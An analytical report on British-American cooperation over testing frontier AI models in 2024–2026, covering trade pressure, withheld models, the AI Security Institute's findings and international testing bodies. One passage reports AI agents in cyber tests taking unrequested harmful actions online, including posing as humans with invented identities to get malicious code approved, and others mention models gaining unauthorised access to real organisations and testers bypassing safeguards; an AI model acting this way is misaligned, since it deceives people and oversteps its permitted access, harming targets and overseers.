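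The US Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* promised that the two countries' AI safety institutes would "work seamlessly with each other". In late 2024 the institutes jointly tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before either was released, which was more than the memorandum called for. The memorandum did not oblige them to cooperate, but this made little difference while both governments wanted the work done.

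Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, and the American institute's director left soon afterwards. In June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, complaining of "censorship and regulations" imposed in the name of national security. It would still make voluntary agreements with developers and test whether models could help with cyber-attacks or biological and chemical weapons. Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* reports that it was also meant to guard against what the administration saw as excessive regulation by foreign governments. If Britain had passed its frontier AI bill, the American center, the AI Security Institute's closest partner, might have had instructions to oppose it.

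### The Tech Prosperity Deal

The second agreement came out of Trump's state visit in September 2025. Its full text, published by the White House as *Memorandum of Understanding*, covers AI, nuclear energy and quantum technology. On AI, the governments intended to run joint research programmes, promote exports of chips, data centres and models, and advance "pro-innovation AI policy frameworks". Under one clause, the two testing bodies will work on measurement and standards, study the most advanced models and exchange staff. The word "safety" appears in the passage on nuclear power but not in the one on AI.

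By its own terms, the deal is not legally binding and commits no money, and either government can leave by giving notice. Ministers were to set up a working group within six months of the deal taking effect. But it would take effect only "alongside substantive progress" on the Economic Prosperity Deal, a trade agreement from May 2025, so Starmer had accepted a text that let Washington delay work on AI because of a disagreement about food. The official summary of the 2024 partnership contains no such condition.

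Washington paused the technology deal within three months. In December 2025 Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said Britain had to make "substantial progress" in the trade talks before the deal could resume. TRT World's *UK seeks swift talks after US pauses tech cooperation deal* cites a *Financial Times* report that American officials were frustrated by British rules on food and industrial goods. Peter Kyle, who had once promised to regulate American AI companies, was by then business secretary and had been in Washington for trade talks the week before the announcement.

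Work on the US-UK tech deal restarted cautiously in February 2026, with talks on nuclear power and a joint summit on fusion, according to CNA's *US-UK tech deal cautiously restarts with focus on nuclear projects, FT reports*. The Russian state agency RIA Novosti, summarising the same *Financial Times* article, reported that the AI and quantum parts were making no progress. In October, Kirkwood (2026) still called the revival partial in *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions*. By then, American companies had abandoned some of the £31 billion of investment in Britain, mostly in AI infrastructure, that they had announced alongside the deal.

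The suspension probably did less harm to AI testing than to the rest of the programme. By its terms, the deal does not affect existing agreements, so the 2024 partnership could continue without the deal. In May 2026 Microsoft signed testing agreements with both the British and American bodies, according to ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published in October 2026, still names its American counterpart as a partner.

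### Pressure over taxes and online safety

The clearest American demand concerns the digital services tax, which takes 2% of what search engines, social media sites and online marketplaces earn from British users. It applies only to companies with revenues above £500 million worldwide and £25 million from users in Britain, so Google and Amazon pay it. Trump's first administration threatened tariffs over the tax in 2020. In February 2025 a White House memorandum extended the threat to any country whose taxes or regulations "discriminate" against American firms.

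The threat became more specific in August 2026. Ventura (2026), in *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat*, reports that the administration said its threatened 100% tariff was "not a bluff". Burnham's government replied that it was willing to discuss the digital services tax. According to a Politico report cited by Kirkwood, the government was thinking of replacing the tax once an international alternative existed, rather than simply scrapping it. The tax was still in place in October.

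Washington also objects to the Online Safety Act of 2023, which requires social media and search companies to protect users from illegal and harmful material. Kirkwood thinks the act may be even more contentious than the tax. Talks on both had stalled when the technology deal restarted.

None of these demands mentions the frontier AI bill. The claim that Britain shelved the bill, or refused to sign the Paris statement, to please Trump is an inference from timing and from remarks by unnamed Labour sources. Kirkwood's suggestion that Burnham might trade away some of Britain's power to regulate technology is a prediction, and by October Burnham had offered to discuss one tax with the Americans.

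Critch and Luke, in *The UK in the AI regulation debate*, think commentators overstate Washington's influence on British AI policy. They point out that Starmer's AI plan of January 2025 already presented light regulation as one of Britain's strengths, and that his ministers were loosening rules across the economy and had forced out the chair of the competition regulator, whom they saw as an obstacle to growth. Critch and Luke conclude that Labour would have avoided a strict AI law whoever was US president.

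That explains why ministers were receptive to American views, but it doesn't show that those views had no effect. Critch and Luke also wrote soon after the Paris summit, before Washington had suspended a technology deal or threatened a 100% tariff over a 2% tax. A minister who had seen both could guess what might follow a law aimed at OpenAI and Google without being told by an American official. Such pressure leaves no documents, so it is hard to prove or rule out.

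### A defence partnership and a request to withhold models

Burnham announced the third agreement on 22 September 2026, the day he met Trump in New York. It links the Ministry of Defence's Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce with the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. They are to speed up the supply of AI systems that both countries' forces can trust and use together, and to help protect critical infrastructure, according to Business Quarter's *UK-US AI partnership targets critical infrastructure* (2026). The Business Times' *UK’s Burnham to announce new AI defence partnership with US* also lists sea lanes and air space among the things to be protected, but mentions no budget, deadline or duty on either side. The partnership may well be useful to the armed forces, but it gives Britain no part in deciding how AI companies should behave.

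On the same day, Burnham told the United Nations that the AI Security Institute worked "hand in glove" with the United States and the leading AI companies, the Otago Daily Times reported. His office said Britain expected "full and total visibility" of new frontier models. Within three days, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their new models from the institute until American officials had tested them. A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

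The request came from the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that a senior American official said the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners saw the models. This is reasonable if a model can find unrepaired weaknesses in software. But British hospitals and power companies run much of the same software, and the British government would get the warning later.

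The official also said this had been American policy for "every new frontier model". The institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release at the start of September, which is hard to reconcile with that statement unless the Americans had already finished with it. Anthropic withheld another model, Mythos 5.1, from the institute that month. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) quotes a letter from Henry de Zoete, one of the institute's directors, telling MPs that no organisation outside the United States had been given access to the model. Anthropic said it was coordinating with the American government to extend access to foreign partners, according to the Greek news site enikos.gr.

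The administration had dropped its request by 11 October, according to a *Daily Telegraph* report cited by The Straits Times in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The next day, Kanishka Narayan attributed Britain's access to "the conversations we've had" with Washington. The Indian Express reported that he also said anyone who relied on another country's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

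If Narayan is right about the conversations, the alliance helped Britain. A country with weaker ties to Washington might have waited longer or got nothing. But the Americans may simply have completed their review. Either way, neither the 2024 partnership nor the 2025 deal entitled Britain to see the models, so British officials had to ask.

### The two testing bodies

The American body changed its name again in 2026, after Trump ordered federal departments to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence".

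| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Name in 2023 | AI Safety Institute | AI Safety Institute |
| Name in late 2026 | AI Security Institute | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) |
| Part of | Cabinet Office | Department of Commerce |
| Yearly budget | About £60 million planned, before the extra money in the 2026 Budget | About $10 million |
| Access to models | Voluntary agreements with developers | Voluntary agreements with developers |

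If each employee cost $250,000 a year, including overheads, the American budget reported by the Associated Press would pay for 40 people, less than half the number of technical staff at the British institute, and leave nothing for computing.

The American body's budget is a poor measure of what it can do, though. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the body had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with the safeguards weakened or removed, which lets testers see what a model could do for someone who bypassed them. The body can also test models in classified facilities and borrow experts from other agencies through a group called the TRAINS Taskforce. Its budget may not include those experts' salaries.

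The American body's main advantage over the British one is the backing of the American government. Neither body has a general power to make a company hand over a model, but a request from the White House is difficult for an American company to refuse. According to Business Standard, the American government went further earlier in 2026 and blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. Britain spends more than the United States on examining models but has much less control over who gets to examine them.

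The White House has also become more involved in CAISI. Around April 2026 Lutnick invited Kratsios and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, to help manage it, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Kratsios had announced the suspension of the technology deal, and Cairncross's office had asked the companies to withhold their models. Good relations between British and American scientists will therefore help Britain less if either man disagrees with it about something else.

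### The White House accord and the talks with China

Trump had dismissed the need for any guardrail beyond a strong president, and Business Standard reported that he called worldwide AI regulation a "globalist scheme" in September 2026. But a week after meeting Burnham, he signed a set of safety promises called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, OpenAI's president and the heads of Google, Nvidia and Anthropic also signed it.

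Indian Defense News' *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (2026) describes the terms of the accord, which is voluntary, though the White House calls it "morally binding". Companies are to monitor what their models can do and how well the models follow instructions, during both training and use. They will also commission independent assessments and set up board committees to receive the results and see that problems are fixed. The accord also aims to preserve America's technological lead. Trump evidently objects less to guardrails than to foreign governments imposing them.

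Britain did not sign the accord, and its reported terms give the AI Security Institute no role. British users may still benefit, because companies usually sell much the same model in both countries. The institute would also be well qualified to carry out some of the outside assessments, but could do so only if the companies invited it and Washington did not object.

That month, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States also announced a channel with China for dealing with AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" between the two governments, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Britain has no seat in these bilateral talks. Burnham had offered to be an "honest broker" three days earlier, and the two largest AI powers had now shown that they could talk without one. He may still benefit, since an international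 agreement is more likely if Washington and Beijing are already discussing accidents.

### British evidence and American decisions

Even without much power over companies, an ally might influence American policy by discovering something first. The most likely example is the institute's evaluation of Claude Mythos in April 2026, which showed that the model could exploit weaknesses in computer security. Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, said many countries wanted to learn from the work, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). The American government later became much more cautious about who could use such models. But it had its own testers and reports of AI agents breaking into computer systems, and no public evidence links its decisions to the British results. If those results did contribute, they may have helped persuade the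 American government to keep the next models within the United States.

British findings affect companies more directly, because a developer can fix a weakness without a policy change in Washington. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. This gives Britain influence over American products, but it depends on access that the American government has already interrupted once.

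Britain may have a chance to influence American AI policy in early 2027. Trump's new Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, has 120 days from October to recommend how the federal government should respond to advanced AI. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* says the force's work includes standards and how AI companies report breaches. The British institute has evidence to offer on both subjects.

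Britain has also been looking for other partners. In April Kendall said it would work with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada, and insisted that this would not weaken its ties with the United States. On 13 October Narayan announced a renewed partnership with Canada. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) lists sharing information about frontier risks, coordinating tests and exploring staff exchanges. These terms are close to what Britain and the United States agreed in 2024. Canada can help Britain test American models but can't give it access to them.

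## Testing models without legal powers

The AI Security Institute has no power to demand a model, so it relies on voluntary agreements. Britain, like Canada, sees an unreleased American model only if its developer allows it. The institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* gives two reasons for this work: governments learn about the risks of new models, and companies learn how to make them more secure. Companies cooperate largely for the second reason.

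### What the companies agree to, and what they get

Ministers have also signed broader memoranda with individual companies, mainly about using AI. Peter Kyle announced one with Anthropic in February 2025, along with the institute's new name. Meyer (2025) described it in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* as a deal to help transform public services. Computer Weekly's *Government renames AI Safety Institute and teams up with Anthropic* reported that the government's new Sovereign AI unit arranged the deal and planned more with other companies. Computer Weekly also reported a later partnership with Google DeepMind, meant to give scientists access to advanced models and help streamline government.

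These deals make the government a customer of companies whose models it also tests. A developer may not want to annoy a large customer by refusing a test, but a government that runs its services on a company's model will also hesitate to punish that company. People also move between government and the companies. In September 2026 Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, to complain that Matt Clifford had taken a global lobbying job at Anthropic while remaining chair of a public research agency. She called this a "clear conflict of interest" (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

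The usefulness of access to a model depends on when testers get it and whether the model still has its safeguards, the training and filters that make it refuse dangerous requests. If testers find a dangerous weakness before release, the developer can fix it or delay the release, but afterwards testers can only warn people.

The institute's early access may have been poor in this respect. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a 2024 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, inferred from Anthropic's published account that the institute had received only "maximally shallow access" to the model of that name. Google DeepMind, by contrast, had let outside testers turn its safety filters down or off. According to the post, users have far more time than testers to find ways round a model's safeguards, so a short test of the protected version can miss dangerous abilities that emerge later.

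Access seems to have improved since then. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* says the company gave government testers prototypes of its safeguards to attack before deploying them. The company found that deeper access led to more sophisticated discoveries, and called the testers' outside view of its evidence and monitoring "invaluable". It was getting skilled attackers who would report weaknesses to it privately. A developer can also tell customers and politicians that a government has examined its model, which is useful if it would prefer to avoid regulation. By December 2025 the UK institute had found ways round the safeguards of every system it had tested, though the safeguards were improving.

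### What the institute found in 2026

In its best-known test of the year, the institute examined Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April but kept from the public because it was so good at finding security flaws. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the institute was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive the model for safety testing. The institute published its results six days after the announcement.

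The testers used a cyber range, a simulated company network on which a model can attempt an attack without harming anyone. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the full 32-step attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It also did better than earlier models on shorter security puzzles, but the AI Security Institute said the improvement on long attacks was more significant.

Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely, since three successes are statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. But an attacker can try repeatedly, and at a rate of 30%, five independent attempts would give an 83% chance of at least one success. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* adds that the model did better with more computing power, so the score was probably not its limit. However, the testers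 had given it explicit instructions and access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to obtain.

The government acted on these results within two days. On 15 April Kendall and Jarvis (2026), in *AI cyber threats*, warned business leaders that AI models were becoming able to do work that had once required rare expertise. Computing reported that the ministers wanted company boards to take responsibility for cyber-security. The Bank of England and the Treasury also arranged to meet finance chiefs about the threat, according to City AM's *AI security officials test Anthropic cyber threat*. Farrell (2026), in *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos*, thought few governments had ever responded so fast to a new model, but noted that Britain had expertise without enforcement power. Ministers could tell companies to prepare for Mythos but had no say over whether Anthropic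 released it.

During routine cyber-security tests that summer, the institute found that some of the AI agents it was testing took harmful actions on the live internet that nobody had asked for. The researchers found unsanctioned behaviour in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%, according to Callahan, writing for the news site Forkast. Those 10 runs contained 19 separate actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. One run could include several actions, so these counts don't show how much more likely Mythos 5 was to misbehave.

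In the worst case, an agent invented online identities and posed as a human to get approval for malicious code it had written. Narayan told The Indian Express that the actions had failed, that the institute had stopped them quickly, and that the public could not use the versions involved. The institute said that some of the activity had been sustained and directed at real people and organisations. The agents had been able to reach those people and organisations, so the institute's own precautions had also been inadequate.

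Narayan cited the episode as proof that Britain needed the institute. According to Callahan, two members of the US Congress, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, used it to argue for their AI Kill Switch Act. They were using British test results to support the kind of law that the British government had rejected for Britain.

The AI Security Institute can also test open models without anyone's permission. It found that two recent Chinese ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. It also reports that a third, Kimi K3, which it tested jointly with its American counterpart, was behind the leading American closed models. If Britain lost all access to unreleased American models, it could still study similar abilities in open ones, but by the time it did, anyone else could be using them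 too.

### The model Britain did not get to test

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the institute first. This was the first time the company had left the institute out of its pre-release evaluations, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The model had relaxed safeguards and was available only to approved partners in Project Glasswing, the programme Anthropic had set up around the original Mythos.

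Anthropic declined to explain its decision. The *Financial Times* broke the story, which the Azerbaijani site Minval Politika summarises in *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*. Some British officials suspected that the American government had asked for the restriction, but could not confirm it. A government source feared that this was the start of a trend in which the institute would lose access to the most advanced models. In August, the Cabinet Office had already ordered an urgent assessment of what losing access would mean.

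Officials had reason to suspect Washington. In June an Amazon researcher had reported a way round the safeguards of Fable 5, another Anthropic model, and the US commerce department had placed export controls on both Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic then restricted access for everyone, including Americans. Two weeks later the commerce secretary let a list of trusted organisations use Mythos 5 (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). Reddie doubts that export law, designed for goods and software that cross borders, fits a model that stays on American computers while foreigners use it remotely. But a company that had just faced export controls would be unlikely to test the law by sending its next model to London.

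Anthropic was also in a poor position to defy the administration. The Pentagon had labelled it a supply chain risk in March, after it refused to relax its limits on autonomous weapons, and two lawsuits were still unresolved in May, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The company was also preparing to sell shares to the public.

American policy is the most likely reason Anthropic skipped the British tests of Mythos 5.1. In October LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* said that Anthropic had stopped the British review because of a White House request, though it is odd that OpenAI could give the institute GPT-6 Astra in the same weeks. The lawyer Preston Byrne suggested that Britain might get American software earlier if it were not "the global leader in censorship", according to The Next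 Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. But British law on online speech can hardly be the reason, because nobody else outside the United States got the model either.

Liam Byrne's business committee had asked the institute for a meeting in July, heard nothing definite for almost two months, and was then offered a date when MPs would be away. On 7 September, Byrne complained to Henry de Zoete, one of the institute's directors, that "this is not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament" (Byrne, 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*).

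De Zoete told Byrne in his letter that no organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1, and that the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. He added that the institute was "in daily conversation" with companies including Anthropic and had long-standing arrangements to test major developers' models, ITPro reported. These arrangements did not oblige Anthropic to hand over Mythos 5.1, so Britain could still be left without it.

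On 9 September Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, asked Andy Burnham about the episode in the Commons. According to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*, the prime minister agreed that AI posed risks to national security, said it could also help reduce them, and noted that he had given Narayan a seat in cabinet. The prime minister had no power to order a test. The government's main remedy was to lobby Washington, which Narayan did successfully, by LBC's account.

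| Model | Developer | Date in 2026 | Did the institute get it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | April | Yes |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 1 September | Not before release |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Early September | Yes, before release |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 22 September | Reportedly withheld at the White House's request |
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI | 22 September | Reportedly withheld at the White House's request |
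| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | October | Yes, under test by 12 October |

The Next Web had suggested judging the Mythos 5.1 decision by Anthropic's next launch. Opus 5.5 launched three weeks later, and the institute was reportedly left out again. According to The Indian Express, Narayan named only Gemini 4 Argon when he announced in October that testing had resumed, so it is unclear whether the institute ever saw Mythos 5.1.

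### "Full and total visibility"

On 22 September, Burnham's office demanded full visibility of new frontier models. The Otago Daily Times reported that officials had "made clear" this expectation to AI leaders, and that it was meant to strengthen Britain's preparedness and resilience. On the same day, Anthropic and OpenAI launched the models they had reportedly been told to withhold.

Full visibility, taken literally, would go far beyond the existing agreements. In their November letter to Burnham, the institute's directors warned that companies increasingly use their most powerful models internally for months before release, and may never release some of them. Developers also set their own limits on acceptable risk, and outsiders often cannot check whether they keep to them. Full visibility would presumably mean seeing these internal models, with and without safeguards, and knowing what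 the company was using them for. A test in the week before a launch provides none of this. It would also come too late if the danger came from a model that had been helping to build its successor.

No company had publicly agreed to the demand by early December. On 30 November Burnham was still calling on companies to be transparent, and he offered them the institute's help with independent evaluations, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. He had recently spoken to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind about the risks. Three days later a Foreign Office minister, Chris Elmore, said the institute "continues to test the world's most capable models prior to their deployment". His written answer, UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), describes strong relationships with the developers but mentions no new right of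 access.

### What Britain could use as leverage

Onwurah has raised the idea of barring companies from selling untested models in Britain. In ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, Stuart Harvey, who runs the data firm Datactics, said the government "shouldn't need their permission" and should consider making transparency a condition of operating in the country. A sales ban is appealing because it works on foreign companies. Anthropic can train and store a model in America, but it needs to do business in Britain to have British customers.

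A ban would have had no effect on Mythos 5.1, which no British customer could buy. It could have affected Opus 5.5 and the two new OpenAI models. Their developers would probably have obeyed the White House and kept the models out of Britain until it relented. The White House did so within 19 days, and the institute would then have needed time for its tests, so British businesses would have gone without these models for perhaps a month.

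The usual objection to a ban is that Britain might lose access for much longer. A company could decide that the British market was not worth the trouble, and Washington could respond with tariffs. British banks and hospitals might then have to manage without the best models, and a few months later attackers abroad could be using comparable open models.

The EU's experience gives the objection some support. The EU has a much larger market than Britain and a binding AI law, but its cyber-security agency got access to Mythos 5 only after a three-month delay, according to Tweakers' *Europese cyberwaakhond kan Mythos 5 na maanden vertraging testen*. The British institute had received the first Mythos model promptly, though Britain had no such law. Anthropic presumably expected to learn more from the British testers. But American restrictions caused part of the European delay, so the comparison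 is weak evidence of how the company would have responded to a sales ban.

A milder rule would avoid some of these problems. A developer could sell a model in Britain once it had offered it to the institute for a fixed period, even if the institute had not finished its tests, so slow testing could not delay releases beyond that period. The rule would still conflict with an American order to withhold a model, but it would stop a company from leaving Britain out simply because that was easier. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, wants testing to be compulsory for similar reasons. The Next Web quoted a post in which he said that an institute relying on volunteers "has no teeth".

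Under a liability rule, a developer whose AI agent broke into a British company's systems would have to pay for the damage, even if it had not intended this. The rule would work without access to the model beforehand. It would also give developers a reason to seek outside tests, particularly if a court treated a good test as evidence that they had taken care. The risk is real, since Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its own evaluation runs in July and found three in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations.

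But Parliament would have to decide who was responsible. In Anthropic's three cases, the company blamed badly configured test environments that belonged to someone else. In the institute's own tests, civil servants were running the agents that targeted real people. A law that made the operator pay would have applied to the British government, while one that made the developer pay might discourage companies from lending the institute models without safeguards. A victim would also need the company's records to prove what its agent had done. And compensation would be little help if an attack caused more damage than any company could pay for.

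Britain has more direct power over people and offices on its own territory. Google DeepMind is based in London, and other American developers have staff in Britain. In principle, an Act could require any of them to hand over information or submit to inspection. This would work best on DeepMind, whose parent company had already let the institute test Gemini 4 Argon. It would work worst on a developer with only a small sales office, whose staff knew little about the next model. If the duty depended on having researchers in Britain, companies could avoid it by moving them elsewhere. A duty based on sales would be fairer to DeepMind.

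MPs can already question these companies because they have a presence in the UK. In October, executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta appeared before Byrne's committee. According to LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told*, OpenAI's Tom Duff Gordon said the company had scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't refuse enough", and Anthropic's Lord Booth-Smith said Mythos was finding tens of thousands of vulnerabilities a month. Both claims are useful to know, but MPs had no independent way to check them.

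The government could also refuse to buy a company's models for public services unless the institute had tested them. This would not require a new Act. The lost sales would probably be small for a company as large as OpenAI, but losing a government customer on safety grounds would be embarrassing. Tom Ough of the website UnHerd thinks Britain could gain more leverage by building on open models and greatly expanding its data centres, according to The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*. Britain could threaten a ban more convincingly if it had a decent alternative, but building one would take years.

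AI developers increasingly say they want outside checks. In July, Hassabis, Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman each published a plan that included independent testing and a US-led body, according to *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026). Amodei went further in a November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which called for testing, audits and measures to manage the pace of development, IBTimes UK reported. His proposals include compulsory audits, evaluators working inside the companies, a 60- to 90-day pause before a new model helps build the next one, and possibly a government power to block training or releases, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026). David Sacks, a White House adviser, called the plan regulatory capture, meaning that big companies would shape the rules to suit themselves.

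Evaluators inside the companies would have a much fuller view than any Britain has been offered. But under an American-led system, they would report first to an American body. The institute would then have to persuade both that body and the companies to share the evaluators' findings.

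## Institutes and laws in other countries

Britain has to ask American companies for access to their models, and most other governments have even less access. Several have borrowed the idea of a testing institute from Britain's AI Security Institute, along with some of its methods and some free software. Britain has not passed a frontier AI law for them to copy.

### Which institutes followed the British one

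Governments set up close to a dozen agencies after the Bletchley summit, according to Hersey and Yoo's *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name* (2025). The table lists the main ones.

| Place | Body | Started | Legal power over developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | AI Safety Institute, now CAISSI | Announced November 2023 | None |
| Japan | AI Safety Institute | February 2024 | None |
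| Singapore | AI Safety Institute | 2024 | None |
| EU | AI Office | 2024 | Enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models |
| Canada | AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | None |
| South Korea | AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | None |
| France | National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security | Early 2025 | None |
| Australia | AI Safety Institute | Announced November 2025 | None; the government plans a separate regulator |

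Governments usually leave safety testing to a regulator, as with medicines and aircraft, but Sunak gave AI testing to a team of researchers who could not ban anything. Japan, Canada and South Korea set up the same kind of body, under the same name, within about a year of the Bletchley summit. They probably copied the British one, although a body without powers is also the easiest kind to create quickly because it doesn't need a law.

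LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* says the institute inspired others "modelled after it across the world", including the American center and the Chinese AI Safety Network, but neither example is convincing. The Biden administration announced its institute in the same week as Sunak's, before the British one had tested anything, and the Chinese network links organisations that already existed.

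Singapore had its own expertise. According to The Straits Times' *AI industry can learn from aviation and nuclear safety*, it launched AI Verify, a toolkit for checking whether AI systems are fair, robust and explainable, in 2022, a year before Britain had a taskforce. Singapore may have borrowed little from Britain beyond the name of its institute. The EU created its AI Office to enforce the AI Act.

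No other country has matched Britain's budget for its institute. Canada gave its institute C$50 million over five years, or about £5.5 million a year, less than a tenth of what Britain had planned to spend even before the 2026 Budget. Australia started with A$29.9 million, roughly £15 million, and a parliamentary committee there has since asked for more, Piper Alderman reports. Institutes this small can't test every important model themselves, so they have good reason to use British methods and results.

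South Korea, unlike Britain, provides for its AI safety institute in law. The provision is in the AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, and a minister who wanted to remove it would need parliament's approval.

Britain had less influence when it renamed its own institute. The United States dropped "safety" from its institute's name four months after Britain did. It later dropped the word from the name of the institute's industry consortium, which had about 280 members, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. FedScoop attributes the consortium's new name to Trump's policy. Canada and Singapore were still running AI Safety Institutes in July 2026.

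### The international network

The network originally called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes grew out of the Seoul summit and first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. China and India are not members.

Before that first meeting, the American, British and Singaporean institutes led a trial in which several countries tested the same open model, Meta's Llama 3.1. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) calls it a "proof-of-concept" for international testing. The exercise drew attention to how much small differences in set-up could change a score. This matters if governments are to rely on each other's tests, because a developer whose model gets different results in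 Britain and Japan can quote whichever it prefers.

A second exercise, published in February 2025, tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and Britain led it, according to the Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The teams worked in ten languages, including Telugu and Kiswahili, and found that safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English. A company that tests its model only in English could miss these weaknesses.

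The third exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents. Singapore led the tests for fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led those for cyber-security. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cyber-security tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). Because testing agents was still so new, the teams focused on how to do it rather than on ranking the models.

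The United States helped lead the first exercise but is not listed as a participant in the other two, including the one reported in the Australian government's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). The results of both were published after Trump returned to office. The network therefore did much of its joint testing without the government that has the most influence over frontier companies.

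In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and renamed themselves the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced that Britain had become the network's coordinator. The new name mentions measurement and evaluation but not safety, the reason for doing them. That probably made it easier for the Trump administration, and for members who mainly want people to trust and buy AI, to stay in the network.

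The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out how far the members agreed. They thought evaluators should decide what they want to learn before starting a test, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat them, and say how uncertain their results are. They had not settled whether a test must begin with a theory of how a model could cause harm. An institute that starts from such a theory might test whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, while one that doesn't might give the model a public exam in biology, which is useful but much less informative about danger.

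Britain coordinated the network's first guidance document, which the members completed around the time of a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. It advises independent evaluators on choosing tests, comparing results and getting the best performance out of a model, so that a badly run test doesn't make a model look harmless. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says that the guidance builds most notably on a document from NIST, the American standards agency, so Britain was partly spreading American work even as coordinator.

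Other members wrote papers on the unsettled questions. Canada's institute argued for publishing as much as possible about a test, except details that would help someone build a weapon or let a developer train its model to pass. France's institute advised small institutes to work out first which decision a test could change, and to start with a quick version of the test. Institutes without Britain's funding therefore had guidance on these problems from countries other than Britain.

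The institute has also spread its methods through Inspect, the testing software it released free in May 2024. A tester can write a task once, run it on many models and read a record of each step a model took. METR, an American non-profit that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, moved its tests to Inspect. There is no public count of how many governments use it, and those that do can change it freely. Inspect makes results easier to compare across countries, but using it doesn't commit anyone to acting on them.

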